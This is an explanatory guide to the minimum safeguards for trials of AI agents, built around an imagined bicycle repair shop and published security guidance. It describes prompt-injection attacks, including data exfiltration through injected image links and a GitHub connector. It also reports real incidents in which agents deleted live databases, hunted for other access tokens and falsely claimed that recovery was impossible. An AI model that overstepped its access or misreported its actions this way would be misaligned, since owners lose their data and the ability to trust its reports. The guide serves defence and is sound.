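# Minimum safeguards for low-stakes trials of AI agents, and when a deployment has outgrown them

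## Low-stakes trials of AI agents and how to tell whether a failure is cheap

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A tool is a function that lets the agent act on something outside itself, such as by sending an email, running a command or making a payment. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process internal requests. Many begin with a low-stakes trial, in which the worst plausible failure is small, soon noticed, reversible and borne by people who agreed to the risk. An office snack shop or a test copy of a codebase can meet these conditions.

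*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five counterpart agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to widen their access in phases. Following this advice requires judging correctly which tasks are low-risk. That is easy to get wrong, because people tend to consider the harm from one mistake, and an agent can repeat the same mistake for hours. The judgement also determines which safeguards (measures that prevent, limit or reveal harm from an agent) a trial needs.

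### How an agent acts

Researchers and companies do not agree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, which stresses independent work on a user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which stresses models that direct their own processes and tool use. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans for itself, and the more it acts directly instead of advising a person. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent more briefly, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

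An imaginary bicycle repair shop can illustrate the loop. The shop lets an agent answer its email, book repair slots and issue $20 vouchers to customers who complain, about 300 tasks a week in all. A customer writes to ask whether she can move her Thursday repair to Friday. Software around the model, which developers call scaffolding or a harness, combines the shop's instructions, a list of the available tools and the customer's email into one long text. The model produces more text in response, which may be a request to use a tool, such as a search for free slots on Friday. The software recognises the request, runs the search in the booking system and appends the result. The model then runs again on the longer text and this time outputs a request to move the booking. The loop ends when the model produces a final reply or the software reaches another stopping condition, such as a maximum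 number of steps.

The model only produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into an action on the calendar. A builder can put a hard limit at this step, meaning a limit that software outside the model enforces regardless of what the model outputs.

An agent's wrong action is harder to catch before it does harm than a chatbot's wrong answer. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot can doubt it, check it or ignore it, but when an agent moves a booking to the wrong day, the change has already been made. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives appointments on the wrong date as an example of an erroneous action, and adds that a wrong medical appointment may affect a patient's health. Email falls in between, because a false sentence in a reply is only an answer, but the agent has sent it in the shop's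 name before anyone at the shop could read it.

Errors also accumulate over steps, as Toner and colleagues note about agents in general. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a twenty-step task about 82%. Independence is a crude assumption, and the actual success rate may be higher or lower. An agent that rereads the calendar after changing it may catch its own mistake. An agent that starts from an invented stock figure, an example from IMDA, may order far too much or too little even if it carries out every later step correctly.

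### Text from strangers

The repair shop's agent reads whatever people send it, and some of them may try prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads to make it follow their instructions instead of its owner's. In one harmless case that spread online, Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, added a line to his LinkedIn profile asking any language model to include a recipe for flan in its message. NDTV reported that he then received a recruiter's message with a job opportunity and a full flan recipe. When asked whether the post was satire, he replied, according to the Daily Dot, that the recruiter had admitted it. The evidence is his own account and his screenshots.

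Prompt injection can work because the scaffolding puts the shop's instructions and the customer's email into one text, from which the model predicts the next piece. A database can keep commands apart from data, and programmers have used that separation to prevent an older family of attacks, but a language model has no such separation. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that filters and training lower the success rate of an injection but may never bring it to zero. It advises designers to assume that an attacker can do the worst that direct access to the agent's tools would permit.

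For the repair shop, this means assuming that anyone who can send an email may be able to issue a voucher. Telling the agent to be strict about vouchers makes that less likely, but does not change how much the shop could lose if the instruction fails.

### Five questions about stakes

The stakes of a deployment are the harm a failure can do and who suffers it. The harm depends mostly on how bad one failure is, whether anyone can undo it, how fast it repeats, and how soon someone notices. IMDA lists related factors, including how much error the line of work tolerates and whether the agent can change data or only read it. It illustrates reversibility by contrasting a meeting, which the agent can reschedule, with an email to an outsider, which it can't take back. It also warns that agents make decisions too fast for overseers to catch every unauthorised action before it does harm.

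The answers differ from tool to tool, even in a small shop.

| The agent's mistake | How bad is one? | Can anyone undo it? | How fast can it repeat? | Who notices, and when? | Who bears it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A voucher without cause | $20 | Yes, until the customer spends it | As fast as the voucher tool allows | The owner, on checking the accounts | The shop |
| A booking on the wrong day | An idle half hour, or a wasted journey | Yes, until the customer sets out | With each booking request | The customer, on arrival | Mostly the customer |
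| An email with someone else's address in it | Anything from embarrassment to danger | No | With each email | Perhaps nobody | A person who may not know that the agent exists |

A mistake in booking repairs can harm customers more than it harms the shop. The shop loses half an hour at most, which makes booking look like the lowest-stakes task of all, but a customer who carried a broken bicycle across town may have lost a morning's pay. If the agent drops a booking for a brake repair, the customer may go on riding with worn brakes. The owner chose to run the trial and can weigh its risks against its benefits, whereas the customers probably do not know that a trial is going on. A trial in which strangers bear the harm from mistakes is not low-stakes, however little the builder stands to lose.

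Some companies already sort tasks roughly this way. Dayos, a Singapore automation firm whose case IMDA describes, scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Password resets, access requests and status inquiries, which make up 60% of all tickets, were rated low in severity and fully reversible. For these, the agent proposes a solution and the user who asked for help confirms or challenges it. No engineer is involved, but a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30% of tickets, such as mapping corrections between systems, an engineer must approve the agent's fix.

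The scoring is sensible, but it has no separate question about speed or how soon someone would notice a failure. A faulty rule could run for days before the audit catches it. Access requests also fit awkwardly among the reversible tasks, because withdrawing access doesn't undo what someone has already read. A user who receives too much access has little reason to report it.

### Worst-case loss

Three of the five questions have answers in numbers, at least roughly, and multiplying them gives the most an agent could cost before someone stops it:

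worst-case loss = cost of one action × actions per hour × hours until stopped, cut off by any hard limit

Suppose a customer of the repair shop discovers that a certain complaint always gets a voucher and posts the wording online just after closing time. The agent issues 20 vouchers an hour, each worth $20, and nobody checks for 12 hours. The loss is $20 × 20 × 12 = $4,800. If the voucher software had a limit of $100 in any 24 hours, the agent would reach it with the fifth voucher, after 15 minutes, and the loss would be $100, even though the model would be just as susceptible to the trick.

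The formula should use worst-case figures. The rate should be the fastest that the tools and accounts permit, because the ordinary rate would understate the possible loss. The shop's agent handles 300 tasks a week, or fewer than two an hour around the clock, so 20 vouchers an hour is more than ten times its normal traffic. The hours until stopped should cover the longest period when nobody checks on the agent, which for many small businesses is a weekend. Over 36 unattended hours, the loss without a limit grows to $14,400. With the limit it is $200, because a second 24-hour window begins.

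That second window points to a weakness of daily limits. If the agent has a slower fault, such as misreading the shop's policy and sending an undeserved voucher in one task out of ten, it gives away 30 vouchers, worth $600, each week. Spread evenly, that is about $86 a day, which never reaches the limit. After four weeks the shop has lost $2,400, half of what the runaway night would have cost without any limit, and no alarm has gone off. The limit caps each day's loss, but only someone who reads the accounts can end this kind of fault. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents can outpace human monitoring, but this agent is slow, and its fault is hard to notice because every voucher looks normal.

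The formula gives the maximum loss without estimating its likelihood. At the start of a trial, nobody has a sound estimate of that likelihood, and with prompt injection it depends on whether a stranger decides to try. The builder can calculate the maximum using only facts they can look up or set, namely what the agent may do, how fast, and for how long unwatched. IMDA treats risk as a function of both likelihood and impact, and one could object that planning for the worst case makes a small shop spend effort on a loss that may never happen. That objection has some force for a mature system with a long record.

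The formula leaves out some of the worst losses. An agent can leak the customer list in a single email, and a voucher limit won't prevent that. Damage to reputation has no price per action either, since a screenshot of one absurd reply may spread further than a hundred polite ones. The formula also counts only what the builder pays, so neither the $4,800 nor the $100 includes harm to third parties, such as the customer with the worn brakes. A builder has to consider these losses separately. For leaked data, it is usually most useful to ask whether the agent needs to see the data at all.

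### Why builders use live trials

A builder can test an agent entirely in simulation, with a second language model playing the customer, so that nobody loses anything. Such tests are quick and worth running, but simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users in 165 airline and retail service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and gave complete information up front. After an agent's error, they tended to change their approach quietly, while people pushed back. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users than with people.

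Tests with simulated users can underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with real people, which makes the error hard to correct for. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 retail tasks of graded difficulty to participants in four countries. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated user, and 39.0% on tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation. It also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English (39.4% against 50.6%), a gap that a test with a single simulated user would not reveal. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so these success rates are out of date. The mismatch may last longer. Zhou and colleagues tested newer models as simulated users and found that more generally capable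 models were not reliably more lifelike.

Even the people in these two studies were paid to follow instructions. None of them had a real bicycle to collect or wanted free vouchers for themselves. Builders meet customers with real motives like these only in live use, which is one reason Anthropic followed a simulated vending business with a real office shop in *Project Vend*.

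## The minimum set of safeguards in published guidance and how each works

A live trial exposes real customers to the repair shop's agent, so the owner needs safeguards in place before the first email arrives. Governments, security specialists and AI companies have published advice on which safeguards to use.

Some of this advice is older than the agents now in use. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published by OpenAI in 2023, proposed that builders restrict what an agent can do, require approval for some actions, monitor the agent automatically and keep the ability to shut it down. Later guidance kept these ideas and added detail, much of it about security. In 2025, OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, responded to incidents with a list of ten risks for agentic applications. IMDA's framework and the joint guidance from the Australian Cyber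 Security Centre followed in 2026.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre makes more than a hundred recommendations. Some of them, such as requiring an agent to prove cryptographically that it is running unmodified code, are out of proportion for a bicycle shop. A small trial can manage with ten safeguards, most of which have a counterpart in both 2026 documents:

- a written task with a stop condition
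- a sandbox with test data
- narrow credentials of the agent's own
- a list of permitted network destinations
- hard limits on quantity
- drafts, undo and backups
- an approval gate
- a log outside the agent's control
- an off switch with a named person in charge
- notice to the people the agent deals with

### Instructions and hard limits

If the owner wants no customer to receive more than one voucher, they can write that rule into the agent's instructions or build it into the voucher tool.

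If the rule is an instruction, the model receives it alongside the customer's email and will usually follow it. But Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models do not behave identically every time and that an attacker can phrase a malicious request in endless ways. If the rule is in the tool, the model still requests a voucher, but the tool looks up the customer in a table that the agent cannot edit, finds the earlier voucher and returns an error, regardless of what prompted the request.

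Only the rule in the tool is a hard limit. Instructions are still worth writing because they prevent many ordinary mistakes and cover matters that simple software cannot judge, such as whether an apology sounds rude. But the owner shouldn't rely on them when calculating the worst-case loss.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Removing its write access to the logs would block the cleanup no matter who asked for it, whereas an instruction to obey only IT staff would rely on the model to work out who was asking.

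Filters that scan incoming text for prompt injection are harder to classify because they run outside the model, as a hard limit does, but their detection is probabilistic and misses some attacks. Willison notes that vendors often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. If a filter had a 95% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker who sent 20 different emails would have a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each blocked attempt may do better.

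A hard limit also applies only to the route where the builder placed it. IMDA describes computer-use agents, which operate a browser or a whole computer and can do almost anything a person could do there. If the shop's agent can open the voucher system's administration page in a browser, it can create vouchers there without calling the tool that counts them. The owner has to block the other routes to the same action before relying on a limit.

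### The task and the agent's reach

A written task states what the agent should do, what it must leave alone and when it should stop. For the shop, half a page is enough: answer questions about repairs, move bookings within opening hours, offer a voucher when a repair was late, and pass everything else to the owner. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents may find shortcuts that satisfy the wording of a goal but defeat its purpose. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. The Centre also advises builders to make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. The trial also needs an end date, or it may become a permanent service without anyone deciding that it should.

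The written task mainly helps the owner and does not restrain the agent by itself. The owner can use it to work out which permissions the agent needs and, later, to decide whether an odd action in the log was a mistake.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. The agent's programs run inside it, and the surrounding system blocks requests for anything outside. IMDA recommends such environments particularly for high-risk work such as running code. The shop's sandbox could hold a copy of the booking calendar and a voucher tool that issues codes no till accepts. Its customer records should be made up, since leaking real names from a test copy does the same harm as leaking them from the original. A sandbox protects real records only while nothing connects it to them. A password forgotten in a settings file can give the agent access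 to systems outside the sandbox, and faulty code can still cause harm if someone copies it into the live system.

Outside the sandbox, the agent's access depends on its credentials, the passwords or digital keys it presents to other systems. Under the rule of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task needs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's example of overly broad access is a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The Centre recommends giving each agent a separate identity and credentials that expire when the job is done.

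In the shop, the owner would give the agent its own account in the booking system, with permission to view and move bookings but not delete them. The booking system checks these permissions on every request. If the agent used the owner's password instead, it could do everything the owner can, its actions would be recorded under the owner's name, and the owner could not cut it off without changing that password.

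Narrow credentials limit what an attacker can gain by taking over the agent, but they don't prevent misuse of the access that remains. In one form of misuse, which security specialists call the confused deputy problem, someone persuades a program to do something that it has permission to do but they don't. For example, a customer who can't issue vouchers might persuade an agent to issue one. IMDA also says that current authorisation systems fit agents imperfectly, because they usually grant fixed permissions, whereas the access an agent should have may change with the task.

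A firewall or similar program between the agent and the internet blocks any address that isn't on a list of permitted destinations. The shop's agent needs to reach the booking system, the mail server and the company that runs the model. With only these permitted, an injected instruction to upload the customer list to an unknown website would fail.

The mail server is the weak spot because it will deliver to anyone, so the mail tool needs its own rule, such as allowing replies only to an address already in the customer's record. Willison warns that even then, a link or an image can carry data out. An attacker could have the agent include an image whose web address ends with another customer's phone number. When the recipient's mail program loads the image, it sends that address, including the phone number, to the attacker's server. The request comes from the recipient's computer, so it doesn't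 pass through the shop's firewall. Sending plain text without links prevents this. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a related measure for agents that browse the web, which is to let them visit only addresses that trusted sources returned, and none that the agent composed itself.

### Limits on quantity and ways to reverse an action

Hard limits on money, messages, steps and time cap how much an agent can do within its permissions. A step limit ends a task in which the agent keeps repeating a failed search, and a time limit ends one that hangs while waiting for another system. A message limit stops a flood of email. The money limit should cover the bill for the model as well as the vouchers, because an attacker can run up that bill by sending requests that make the agent do a lot of work.

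If the shop runs five copies of its agent and each copy counts only its own vouchers, a $100 limit allows $500 in total. The voucher tool, which all the copies share, should therefore keep the count. Once the total reaches the limit, the tool should refuse further requests and notify the owner.

The shop's daily limit also missed the slower fault, which cost about $86 a day. A second limit of $200 a week would catch that fault on the third day, but it would also block customers with valid complaints for the rest of that week. The owner has to accept this or handle those complaints personally.

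Other safeguards make mistakes reversible. The mail tool can save replies as drafts for a person to send, since no backup can recall a sent email. The booking system can keep the old time when the agent changes an appointment, so the owner can restore it. Backups cover larger losses, such as the deletion of the whole calendar, but only if the agent's credentials don't give access to them. Otherwise, one faulty cleanup could delete both the calendar and its backup. The owner should also restore a backup once before the trial to check that it works. With a nightly backup, the shop can still lose up to a day of changes.

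The guidance recommends an approval gate for irreversible actions, which holds each action until a person allows it. The agent requests the action, and the tool stores the request and shows it to the owner. After approval, the tool carries out exactly what it stored. The owner should see the real recipient and amount from the stored request, because the agent's summary may leave them out. If nobody answers, the tool should do nothing.

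The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Its examples include resetting systems and deleting critical records. IMDA adds making payments and sending communications. Applied literally, that last example would require the owner to approve every reply from the shop's agent. At one email per task and a minute per email, this would take five hours a week.

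Approval also depends on the reviewer's attention. IMDA warns of alert fatigue, in which people stop reading frequent requests, and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much, especially after it has worked well. It recommends short, clear requests, training in the agent's common failures, and regular audits of the approvals.

### Records, the off switch and notice

A log should show what the agent did, independently of what the agent reports. The software that runs the tools records each request, its result and the time where the agent has no permission to write. When the agent tells a customer that it has moved her booking, the log shows whether the booking system accepted the change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends isolating agents from write access to logs and comparing their reports with system records. It also advises holding any request to delete logs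 until a person has reviewed it.

A log doesn't prevent failures, and it shortens them only if someone reads it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and IMDA warn that agents produce more records than people can easily use. IMDA suggests prioritising high-risk actions, such as payments and changes to databases, and setting automatic alerts, such as when an agent repeats the same tool request too often. The shop is small enough for someone to read its log by hand. If the agent misreads the voucher policy in a tenth of its 300 weekly tasks, a random sample of 30 tasks has about a 96% chance of including at least one error. The owner would still have to compare the voucher with the policy to recognise the error. The log will contain customers' names and messages, so the shop has to protect it like any other customer record.

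An off switch must work without the agent's cooperation, because the model may ignore a message telling it to stop or read it late. A reliable switch revokes the agent's credentials and ends its program. It must also cancel any queued work, or emails may continue to go out after the owner believes the agent has stopped.

The time it takes to switch the agent off is part of the worst-case loss. The owner should therefore test the switch during the sandbox stage and measure the time from the decision to stop until the agent's last action. Someone must also be responsible for using the switch, including on weekends. IMDA recommends procedures for taking agents offline and fallback arrangements for serious failures. For the shop, the fallback can simply be to send customers' email to the ordinary inbox again. Switching the agent off doesn't repair anything it has already done, so someone has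 to go through the log to find the customers it affected.

IMDA recommends telling people at the start that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and decide, how the organisation uses their data, and which person they can contact if it malfunctions. This can help failures get noticed sooner, because a customer who knows that an agent moved her booking has a reason to check the new date and a number to call if it is wrong.

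Telling people that an AI agent is in use does not ensure that they consent to it. A customer at a bicycle repair shop may read the notice and continue because she sees no alternative, so the shop should offer a way to reach a person from the start. People whose details appear in someone else's email may never see the notice.

### Untrusted input, private data and outward action

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that cause the agent to send out the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this form of theft.

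A single tool can supply all three. Willison describes a connector between language models and GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Through it, an agent could open private code collections, publish proposed changes and read public problem reports, which anyone can file. An attacker could file a report instructing the agent to copy private material into a public proposal, and the agent could do so. Willison lists similar weaknesses in well over a dozen products from companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the agent's route for sending data out. Users who combine tools from different sources have no vendor to do this for them.

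Meta turned the idea into a design rule, the Rule of Two. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate externally

Meta's properties are broader than Willison's. Property C includes any change the agent can make, such as deleting a file, and property B includes systems that would be dangerous if misused, even if they hold no secrets. An agent that needs all three properties requires supervision, such as human approval, or another reliable check.

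Meta illustrates the choice with an assistant that manages a person's email. A spam message tells it to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The developer can guard against this in three ways, each of which makes the assistant less useful in a different way. To remove A, the developer can let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders. To remove B, they can run it without access to real private data, for instance in a test environment. To restrict C, they can let it write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

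An agent's permissions can also change during a session, provided the change goes in a safe direction. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet, then loses its ability to communicate when it gets access to internal systems. That ability has to stay off because the agent still has the text it read online, and an instruction hidden there could take effect later. Starting a new session with an empty context removes that text. However, if the agent keeps notes between sessions, the hidden instruction may survive in them. IMDA lists such memory poisoning among the common security threats to agents.

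The repair shop's agent has all three properties, since it reads email from strangers, sees customers' names and phone numbers, and can send email and issue vouchers. The shop cannot give up the first property, because answering strangers is the agent's job. It can reduce the second by replacing general calendar access with a look-up tool that returns only the bookings for the sender's address. Someone can forge a sender's address, but if the mail tool replies only to the address on record, the answer goes to the real customer. An attacker who injected an instruction would then have little to steal and no easy way to send it anywhere. The agent would still have some of each property, and the Rule of Two treats each as present or absent, so it doesn't measure how much the risk has fallen.

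The rule also does not cover losses that require no private data. A stranger could persuade an agent with no access to customer records to issue a voucher, because that requires only untrusted input and the ability to act. Meta says the rule addresses the most severe consequences of prompt injection and does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The shop therefore needs its voucher limits whether or not it satisfies the rule.

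### The safeguards in the repair shop

A four-week trial could use the settings below. The last column shows which safeguards hold by themselves and which rely on someone's attention.

| Safeguard | Setting for the shop | What makes it hold |
|---|---|---|
| Written task and stop condition | Half a page of duties and exclusions; an end date after four weeks | The agent's credentials expire on the end date; the owner judges the rest |
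| Sandbox with test data | A copy of the calendar with invented customers, for use before launch and after every change to the agent | The copy has no connection to the real calendar or mail |
| The agent's own credentials | Permission to look up and move the sender's bookings, and no permission to delete | The booking system checks every request |
| Permitted destinations | The booking system, the mail server and the model's provider; replies in plain text to addresses on record | The firewall and the mail tool |
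| Hard limits | Vouchers: $20 each, $100 in 24 hours, $200 from Monday to Sunday. Email: 100 a day. Each task: 20 steps and five minutes. Model: $50 a week | The tools, the scaffolding and the provider's spending cap |
| Drafts, undo and backups | Drafts only at first; earlier booking times stay on record; a nightly backup in an account that only the owner can open | The mail and booking software, once the owner has tested a restore |
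| Approval gate | Email to any new address; any change to a brake repair | The tools hold the request; the owner has to read it |
| Log outside the agent's control | Every tool request and result; the owner checks all vouchers and 30 other tasks a week | Software writes the log; the owner has to read it |
| Off switch and named person | The owner on weekdays, a deputy on weekends | Software cancels the credentials once someone acts |
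| Notice | A line in every email that mentions the agent and gives the shop's phone number | The mail tool adds the line |

If the trial starts on a Monday, the shop can spend at most $800 on vouchers and $200 on the model over four weeks. The owner can therefore cap the financial loss at $1,000 before the agent answers its first email. The slow fault in the voucher policy would cost at most $800, instead of $2,400 with only the daily limit. It would cost $200 if the owner investigated when the weekly limit was first reached.

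The $1,000 does not include harm to customers, so the approval gate covers brake repairs. The booking tool identifies these repairs by the recorded job type. If a customer writes only that her bicycle "stops badly" and the agent books a general check, the booking does not trigger the gate.

A shop that buys a finished agent may not be able to choose these settings. IMDA advises organisations to check whether a supplier offers keys with limited permissions, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool use. If the supplier doesn't, they should consider another product or narrow what the agent does. The repair shop, for example, could have the agent draft replies without giving it access to vouchers.

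### Opening one channel at a time

Someone planning a trial could object that these safeguards keep it from teaching what it is supposed to teach. If the agent works on a copy of the calendar and its replies are held as drafts, it never has to deal with a customer who is angry about its answer.

The objection is right about a permanent sandbox, but the isolation can be temporary. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises widening access in phases and withdrawing it after failures. IMDA suggests starting with trained or experienced users, more secure tools, or lower-risk internal systems, and expanding from there. A builder can open the channel that matters most for what they want to learn and keep the others closed.

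The shop could begin by letting the agent read real email and write drafts that the owner corrects and sends. The drafts show how the agent handles customers' questions, including unclear and rude ones. In the next phase, the agent might answer questions about opening hours by itself, and later move bookings. Vouchers would come last, with a low limit. If complaints rise just after the agent starts to move bookings, the owner can check that change first.

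The owner can learn some things only by letting the agent act without approval. Nobody will try hard to trick it out of a voucher while the owner approves every one, so a month of harmless drafts is weak evidence of how it will handle people who want free repairs. To find out, the owner would have to let it issue real vouchers, and the limit caps how much the owner could lose in doing so.

Opening channels one at a time can also give a false sense of security, because two channels that worked well separately may be dangerous together. An agent that reads strangers' email and only writes drafts cannot send private data out. Once it can send email by itself, an attacker could extract any private data it can access. At each step, the owner should check again for Willison's three properties across everything the agent can now do, not just the newest permission.

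### Where the guidance differs

The three sources differ most clearly on which tasks are suitable for agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre would restrict agents to low-risk and non-sensitive work, and suggests that organisations also consider simpler solutions, including dropping a low-value process. IMDA leaves more to the organisation, which should reduce the risks and then decide whether it can accept those that remain. One of Meta's examples that satisfies the Rule of Two is a coding agent that changes production systems (those in actual use) with little human involvement, provided that the developers filter its input by author. That work is hard to describe as low-risk. A small trial can easily follow the Australian guidance, the strictest of the three, because it doesn't need to start with sensitive work.

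Published guidance also differs on how much to rely on automatic judgement. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends filters against prompt injection and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. It would accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, but keeps human approval for high-stakes ones. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to detect attacks. Meta still prefers human approval and conventional software limits, but is researching agents that could supervise others, because human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for work that runs in the background. In practice, a builder can reconcile these positions by adding automatic checks as an extra layer and calculating the worst-case loss as if those checks will fail.

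OWASP's principle of "least agency", as reported in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, adds to least privilege by limiting an agent to the minimum autonomy its bounded task requires. For example, two agents may have the same permission to move bookings, but one that decides for itself when to move them has more agency than one that follows a fixed procedure. IMDA also distinguishes the actions open to an agent from its freedom to choose among them, and recommends fixed procedures where the work allows them.

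IMDA's framework recommends telling customers that they are dealing with an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, which deals with threats to an organisation's systems, has no comparable recommendation. A shop that followed only the security guidance could protect itself well without telling its customers about the agent.

All of this guidance rests mainly on expert judgement. OWASP drew on hundreds of experts and on known incidents. IMDA collected current practice from government agencies and leading companies, and asked for feedback and examples. The later version of IMDA's framework gives examples of how organisations have applied the recommendations, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann's summary, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. Such examples show that a safeguard is feasible, but not how much harm it prevents. None of these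 bodies reports comparing deployments that used the whole set with similar ones that did not. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably.

The lack of such comparisons matters less for safeguards that the owner can easily test. The owner can test a voucher limit in a few minutes by asking the tool for a sixth $20 voucher on the same day, and can test the off switch by using it. An approval gate is harder to test, because a person who reads the first ten requests carefully may not read the two-hundredth as carefully.

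## Reports of failures in trials and in routine use

Much of the evidence on how AI agents fail comes from individual incidents that journalists or the people involved described. These range from a coding mishap that a customer complained about on social media to break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic investigated in their own systems. Most began in work that somebody regarded as routine or as a test.

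### Instructions that did not hold

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code on a customer's instructions. He wanted a user interface for a database of executives' contact details. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, he had worked with the agent for nine days and kept the database on Replit too. The agent could therefore change the live data as well as the code. Lemkin told it to freeze the code, and returned to find that it had deleted the database. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports his complaint that the agent then fabricated reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible.

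The freeze was only an instruction. The agent still had permission to write to the database, so no hard limit prevented the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* describes earlier complaints from Lemkin about unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data, though he still seemed positive about the product at the end of the eighth day. Most of these details come from his own posts and screenshots. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) adds that Replit's chief executive responded to the incident.

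Nine months later, an agent at PocketOS deleted a live database despite more elaborate rules. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the service for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. The volume held both the live database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds.

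Crane had put safety rules in the project's settings, and Cursor also gives its agent rules. The rule the agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Its literal wording doesn't cover deleting a disk at a hosting company. A person would see that the same caution applies, but an owner who relies on written rules has to hope the model generalises from them the same way.

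Press coverage of both incidents quoted the agents' apologies, and Crane presented his agent's apology as a confession. These apologies are weak evidence of why the agents acted, because a model generates them as it does any other text, by continuing the conversation. The Replit agent's claim about recovery also turned out to be false. The record of requests is more reliable. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the company's systems received a properly authenticated request to delete the volume and carried it out.

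### Access wider than the task

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. He and Railway disagree about whether he could have avoided this. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab lists token types limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious.

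Those narrower token types might not have saved the database. Abdelwahab describes them by where they work, and a token for managing the live service's domains has to work on the live service. The agent could have misused that token in the same way unless it also blocked deletions. The repair shop's agent is safer because its account can move bookings but cannot delete them anywhere.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from an internal log of misbehaviour by the company's coding agent, Claude Code. One agent failed to log in partway through a task and began searching settings files for other access tokens. Another was asked to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a codebase. It deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A third agent, told to "cancel my job", picked the job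 with the most similar name and tried to delete it without confirming whose it was. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to restructure a live database.

Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent tries to help but takes initiative the user did not intend. It describes what the agents attempted in these cases but not what was lost or recovered. Narrower access would have made some of the misunderstandings harmless. For example, if the cluster had let the agent cancel only jobs its own user had started, a wrong guess about the name could not have destroyed a colleague's work.

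Anthropic separately collected 52 overeager actions from real sessions. Employees refused some of these actions when the agent asked for approval, and someone flagged others later. The refusals are unusual evidence because they record actions that an approval gate prevented, but Anthropic does not say how many of the 52 were refusals. It explains that the collection is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in real work, and someone has to capture and label the attempt.

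### Backups and recovery

Both customers got their deleted databases back, but neither could count on that at the time. Lemkin seemed to believe the agent when it said it could not undo the deletion. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that restored an app, including its database, to an earlier state. Replit recovered the data.

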